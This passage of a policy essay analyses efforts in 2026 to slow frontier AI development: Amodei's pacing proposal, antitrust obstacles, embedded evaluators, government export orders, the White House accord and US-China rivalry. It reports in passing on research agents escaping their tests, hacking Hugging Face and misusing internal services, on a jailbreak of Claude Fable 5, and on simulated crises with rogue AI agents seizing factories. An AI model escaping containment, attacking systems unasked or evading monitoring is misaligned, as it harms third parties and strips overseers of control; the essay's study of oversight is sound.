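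Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) described the responses over the next nine hours in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote at about 11 a.m. that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

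Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like the access its own employees have.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
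3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the other frontier developers.

Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thinks it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

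### Promises that cost little to make

Martin says the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had used the same term in July. But Anthropic offered in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, which fits an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

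We cannot tell from the public statements which description is right, because sincere and insincere companies could have posted the same messages on 12 September. Even a developer that intends to continue benefits if its rival halts, and it might persuade the rival to halt by promising to do the same. What each company has since given up is better evidence.

The four executives had not agreed on what slowing down meant either. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quoted Altman's view that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. A company could meet that standard by spending more on safety, no matter how fast its models improved. Amodei's second step, however, would need a common limit and a way to set it.

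Meta, a large competitor, did not join them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown even though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. An employee's signature shows that someone inside a company is worried, but it does not commit the person who decides how fast the company moves.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. The 2026 call was an improvement because it came from people with the authority to slow their own companies down, but it gave them no new way to check on one another.

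### What slowing down would cost

AI shares fell in the week after the call. Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive to keep investors happy. He also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. A slowdown that hurt these companies might therefore hurt the wider economy, which would give politicians a reason to resist it too.

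Altman said in an interview released on the day of the call that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up a 2026 public offering is stronger evidence of sincerity than a post on social media. It is not conclusive, since a company can have financial reasons to wait, and OpenAI's existing investors still expect a return.

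Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 19 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026), but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price.

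Investors evidently did not expect Amodei's proposal to ruin his company. They may have thought that pacing would do Anthropic little harm if its rivals slowed down too, or doubted that anyone would slow down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns and gives them some freedom to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But they now answer to many more people who bought shares in the hope of growth.

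A joint slowdown would cost each company less than slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the saving is the profit a firm would otherwise lose to a rival's progress. This saving is also why outsiders might distrust a joint slowdown. If a rival's progress hurt each firm more than its own progress helped it, both firms would earn more by slowing down together even if AI posed no danger. Customers cannot easily tell whether companies that agree to compete less are motivated by fear of AI, by profit or by both.

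### Competition law

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, since bakers who all agree to bake less bread can charge more for each loaf. Felstead argues that a court could see a coordinated pause the same way, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

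Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competition over price would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that courts might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

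The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They investigate the problem and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in several versions:

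| Version | What each company does | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Signs its own contract with an auditor whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| Formal agreement | Commits to its rivals that it will pause | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |

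Notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to last. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

On 18 September, six days after the call, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini became the first to sue, filing a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claimed the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

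The companies could answer that endorsing an essay is not an agreement to do anything. That defence works best if their promises were vague, but vague promises also give their rivals little to rely on.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not think officials had to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or new laws. The later requests seem to have been broader than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

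Officials gave them little encouragement. In April, well before the call, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption.

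Congress was divided on the idea. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence policy bill.

Clearer guidance might help without a change in the law. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new guidance in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

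Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance to an act of Congress because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name them, so their answers are better evidence of the main arguments than of how common each view is.

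Lawyers also disagree about how much antitrust relief the companies need. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a binding joint limit, but it does not stop a company from testing for longer, inviting evaluators in or choosing to slow down. A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. An agreement to slow down together would reduce that disadvantage, but competition law makes signing one risky. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

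### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described the plan to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company was following its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

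Such access could reduce a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing can collapse if a company can build a long lead in secret. Without revealing a company's research, an evaluator could tell competitors that the company was keeping its word.

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

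OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Having METR at both companies is useful because it can apply similar standards to each. But the agreed scope of its work could matter as much as its access. METR's earlier agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which is part of what a competitor would need to know. Delays matter too, because a company that is slowing down alongside its rivals needs to learn quickly if one of them stops.

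Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that invited them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators who earn far less than the employees beside them to apply for jobs at the company, and argues that evaluators paid similar salaries by the company's investors would not be independent. He thinks the result would probably resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron's fraud came to light.

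METR's conduct so far is more encouraging than that comparison. Its August report contradicted OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Joe Benton was moving from Anthropic to METR, the opposite of the career move Karpf predicts. Still, neither case shows what would happen if an evaluator's finding threatened a product worth billions of dollars. Amodei does not want to rely on invitations forever, and in November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. According to Amodei, the White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

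Evaluators also need companies to make promises specific enough to check. They can confirm that a company ran a test or reported an incident, but they cannot confirm that it is going slowly enough until the companies decide on a maximum pace. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman did not propose until the end of November that developers agree on capability limits.

### Whether anything slowed

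Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after the call, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month.

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. In June Felstead had cited a METR figure of about four months, or eightfold growth in a year.

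These facts rule out a dramatic, publicly visible slowdown, but they are much weaker evidence against a modest one. Companies take months to develop a model, so they had probably done much of the work on the November models before 12 September. METR's trend also covers far more than the ten weeks between the call and its report. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by about 55% in ten weeks. If the pace had halved on the day of the call, they would have grown by about 24%. Results from one or two new models would not be enough to reliably tell which had happened.

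A longer wait would not completely solve the problem, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the call. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer as AI took on more of the work of building AI. If time horizons would otherwise have begun to double every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year, then a doubling time of 3.6 months would be a substantial slowdown, even though it was faster than the June figure. But the published trend would look the same if the call had changed nothing and time horizons would have doubled every 3.6 months anyway.

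Release dates can also be a misleading sign of whether a company has slowed down, since it can delay a product but keep using the model internally, or release a model on schedule after postponing the training of its successor.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. For example, evaluators could compare the planned and actual dates of large training runs, or report that a test result had delayed a release. OpenAI's second pause began eight days after the call, but it followed a model's escape and would probably have happened without any agreement among rivals. In November Amodei was still arguing that the industry needed to slow down, and he described Anthropic's own measures as "first steps".

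### Sacks's dare and the charge of regulatory capture

On the night of the call, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, which it can use to keep out competitors.

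The dare is a poor test of whether a company would join a general slowdown. A company that sincerely fears the danger but would stop only if its rivals did would fail it, just as a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would. The dare is a fairer test for measures that a company can manage alone. Altman accepted that OpenAI could begin without new legislation, and Anthropic took its first step without waiting for others. Admitting evaluators and delaying a share offering both burden a company, but neither commits it to letting a rival overtake it.

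Ferguson made the charge of capture more specific, saying that the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors and that their also wanting an antitrust exemption made the request more suspicious. A large developer can spread the cost of testing and paperwork over billions of dollars in sales, while a new one may be unable to afford it. President Trump took almost the opposite view of the request, asking why executives would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either could be right about a particular rule, depending on which companies it covers and how much it costs them.

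Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but still objects to letting him shape the rules. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also sees Anthropic's plan to go public as a sign that it puts commercial ambition before concern about the danger.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to these suspicions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the company's leaked draft AI bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

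In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum in most areas and leave states free to go further. He also opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to take either position. Critics can reasonably wait to see which bills Anthropic supports, since an essay does not bind it.

### Objections to any slowdown

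Some opponents think that slowing down would be wrong even if the companies were sincere. Zuckerberg is more optimistic about where AI is heading, and ABC News reported that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. Delay also harms people, which Amodei knows from experience because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

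Amodei responds to the concern about foreign competition by limiting the slowdown. He thinks the companies can safely give up no more than their lead over Chinese developers. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The July attack is strong evidence against the claim that each company can ensure safety by itself, since OpenAI's own staff saw several warnings and continued the tests.

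Other critics think the companies are offering too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still improve its rivals' behaviour, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of the influence it uses to justify staying ahead.

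## Whether a government will order the halt that companies cannot arrange

A government can order every frontier developer under its law to stop, send inspectors to check, and punish any that carries on, so rival companies do not need to trust each other. In the two-developer example, a large enough penalty made halting the better choice whatever the rival did. A legislature can impose such a penalty, which companies cannot easily do to each other. Felstead points out that a law also removes the antitrust obstacle.

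An order also works on a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, since it still wants to avoid fines and prosecution.

Before ordering a halt, a government must decide that an incident justifies one. Officials then have the same disagreements that divide companies, and they have their own reasons to let development continue.

### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it can take a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*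 (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

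Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred in a post to "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). All these explanations concern misuse rather than a model seeking power for itself.

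Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. This kind of bargain can work for a jailbreak because the company can block a particular technique and officials can test the result. If the problem were what a model tends to do when nobody is watching, the company and officials might not know when it was safe to lift the order.

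The order was also much narrower than a halt. It applied only to Anthropic, so competitors could keep selling their models. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The order restricted who could use two models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or letting its American staff use the existing ones. A similar order would not have prevented OpenAI's American staff from running the research model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

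The order's legal basis is also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet covered foreigners everywhere. The essay also questions whether someone who only queries a model and reads its answer has received an export, since that person never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

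### The voluntary access framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

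A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump put off signing an order on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

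The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the treatment of both companies as evidence that a licensing system exists in practice. The think tank leans left and often criticizes Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its reading.

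The approval of GPT-5.6 also shows what such reviews can miss. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Hugging Face attack within days of the reported approval. The order's test measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will hack someone without being asked. Because the framework applies only around release, it also doesn't cover incidents in training and internal testing.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September. Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that has not seen the terms cannot rely on them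 to restrain its rivals.

### Why officials may hold back

A government that orders a halt gives up some of the growth it hopes to get from AI. The June executive order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and ABC News reported that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. A government has more at stake when it has backed the developer. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave senior German, Dutch and French officials a simulated crisis involving a company that their government had publicly funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and turning against a strategic asset.

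Governments also want to use the most capable models. The June order directs officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to them for cyber defence, where appropriate. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. Officials may therefore most want to keep the same systems they fear most, as with the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's thought experiment.

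They also depend on the developers for information. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to its tests. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to it. Administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the June order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the centre's independence after a request that its officials report informally to a White House office.

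Officials also disagree with one another. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cited a source who considered Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more reasonable towards Anthropic than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for the company. The Defense Department had been fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. When a government is already in a dispute with a developer, others may see an order against that developer as punishment and learn little about the danger.

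Officials may also hesitate to order a halt because they lack moderate options. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard way to evaluate frontier models and no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. An official who can choose only between private pressure and a worldwide shutdown will probably choose private pressure in all but the worst cases.

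### The White House accord

By September the government was responding to misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of their models reaching systems outside their tests. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second training pause, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

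The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
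4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

These controls cover training, which the June framework largely does not, and directly address the kind of behaviour seen in July. But the accord does not limit how fast capabilities may improve or specify any finding that would require a company to stop. A company could report an escape to its board, repair the environment and carry on, as OpenAI did when it found agents misusing an internal service in early July.

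Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking the accord. Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, so the accord gives competitors little reason to trust each other. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says laws might eventually make sense.

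Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, so his signature is some evidence that the accord requires little of a company that wants to keep its pace.

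### A ban in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Unlike the accord, the act would bind every developer subject to American law, including those that see no danger, so none could gain by continuing while its domestic rivals stopped.

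That breadth also makes the bill hard to pass. If existing models already have the precursor traits, as Reason's title implies, the bill would ban products that people use every day. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill might win more votes, but its drafters would have to specify how much of the work of building AI can be done by AI systems, which already do a growing share of it. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

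The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Anthropic had also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. Such a power would be slower to use than a private letter, but it would be harder to use against a company for political reasons, so rivals would have more reason to take an order seriously.

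### Legal duties to report and powers to stop

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough and that governments need mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate. Some of these measures already exist. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one sign that policymakers are paying more attention to loss of control. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack.

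| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
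| Power to stop a model | None | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

California's SB 53 might not have required a report of the July attack. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test rather than a deception test, so lawyers could argue either way. Competitors might not learn quickly of even a reported incident, because California keeps the reports confidential and does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. A fine of $1 million is also tiny for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

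The European law lets regulators take a model off the market in Europe, including one offered by an American company. But a withdrawal there would not stop the company from running the model elsewhere. The law also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably does not cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's research model.

### Officials in simulated crises

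Exercises give some idea of what officials might do if an AI system escaped and nobody could switch it off. Starting in spring 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the same simulated crisis four times at RAND, an American research organisation, and described the exercise in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Only one of the four groups was made up entirely of officials.

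In the first half of each two-hour session, players faced a scenario in which a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power. Their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan, but thought a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

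In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Every group then wanted to attack the agents and work with other countries, including China. They discussed options ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but doubted that the government could shut down the right systems.

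At least some players in every group wanted plans to keep developing AI for cyber defence during the crisis. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues recorded do not include a halt to frontier AI development. A government might therefore respond to a rogue AI by fighting that system while speeding up work on others.

These four sessions are weak evidence about real decisions. Players had two hours, no preparation and nothing at stake, and Smith and colleagues invited many of them because of their interest in AI. Nobody asked them directly whether companies should stop training. The scenario also begins with a deadly attack, so it skips the earlier stage in which officials have to decide how to respond to an incident that hurt nobody. The full RAND series included 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, according to Rich Girven, but most of those runs posed other problems.

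The European exercises come closer to that earlier decision, although they involved criminals misusing a model rather than a model acting by itself. Each put fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of cabinet members. The officials had no independent way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on its developer. Then a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials' influence over the first company no longer helped. Because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Afterwards, they identified setting such thresholds in advance as one priority.

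## Whether rival states can restrain themselves together

A government can stop the developers within its borders, but not those of a rival state. The June order that cut off customers' access to Anthropic's models could not have halted training runs in China. If the United States and China both want to stop after an incident, each has to rely on the other's word, its own intelligence services or inspectors both agree to admit to judge whether the other has stopped.

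### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why rival states struggle to restrain themselves together in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). States have no higher government to protect them, so they arm themselves. Even a state that only wants to be safe makes its neighbours less safe by arming. They arm in response, and all of them may end up poorer and in more danger. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

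AI systems are especially hard to classify in this way. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. The data centre that trained it might be used for vaccine research the following week. A government that sees its rival's data centres running after an incident therefore learns very little about what the rival intends.

States also have more to lose than companies if they halt and their rival does not. A company that is cheated loses customers and can perhaps go to court, but a state might lose the ability to defend itself, which no court could restore. In the two-developer example, a developer that halts alone gets 0 if no disaster follows. At a 25% risk of disaster, it should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to halt too. If halting alone is worth −5 instead, because the rival gains a military advantage,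 it needs to think its rival is at least 82% likely to halt. The states still have an assurance problem, but each needs much better evidence that the other will halt.

States can also see an incident abroad as an opportunity. If a fault stopped American developers for a year, a Chinese official who thought the fault was limited to OpenAI might see a chance to catch up. American officials would face the same temptation after an incident in China. And if news broke that hundreds of agents had organised an attack, every military would learn that such attacks are possible.

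### Amodei's lead argument

Amodei accepts that this rivalry limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In a passage of his September essay that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that pacing will be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", especially China's. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

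Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, meaning that Chinese developers will match today's best American systems in nine months. If the Chinese keep their usual pace, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead to three months, and a twelve-month pause would leave the Americans three months behind. If the Americans instead slowed to half speed, they would lose one month of lead every two months, so the Chinese would take eighteen months to catch up.

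The calculation depends on what the follower does in the meantime:

| What Chinese developers do during the American halt | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their usual pace | US 3 months ahead | US 3 months behind |
| Slow to half their usual pace | US 6 months ahead | US 3 months ahead |
| Speed up by a quarter | US 1.5 months ahead | US 6 months behind |
| Steal the best American model at the start, then keep their usual pace | US 6 months behind | US 12 months behind |

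A follower may slow down when the leader does, because it has less to copy. If Chinese developers relied heavily on American models and published results, a halt that also stopped American releases would set the United States back less than Amodei's rule implies. But a follower could speed up if a halt brought it customers, investment and frustrated American researchers.

Theft could leave little room for caution. A halted company still has its best model on its servers, and a thief who copied the weights would immediately gain what might otherwise take nine months to build. The last row of the table exaggerates the effect, since the thief would not gain the American company's chips or staff. Still, a government that wanted time for safety research would have good reason to use part of the halt to improve security.

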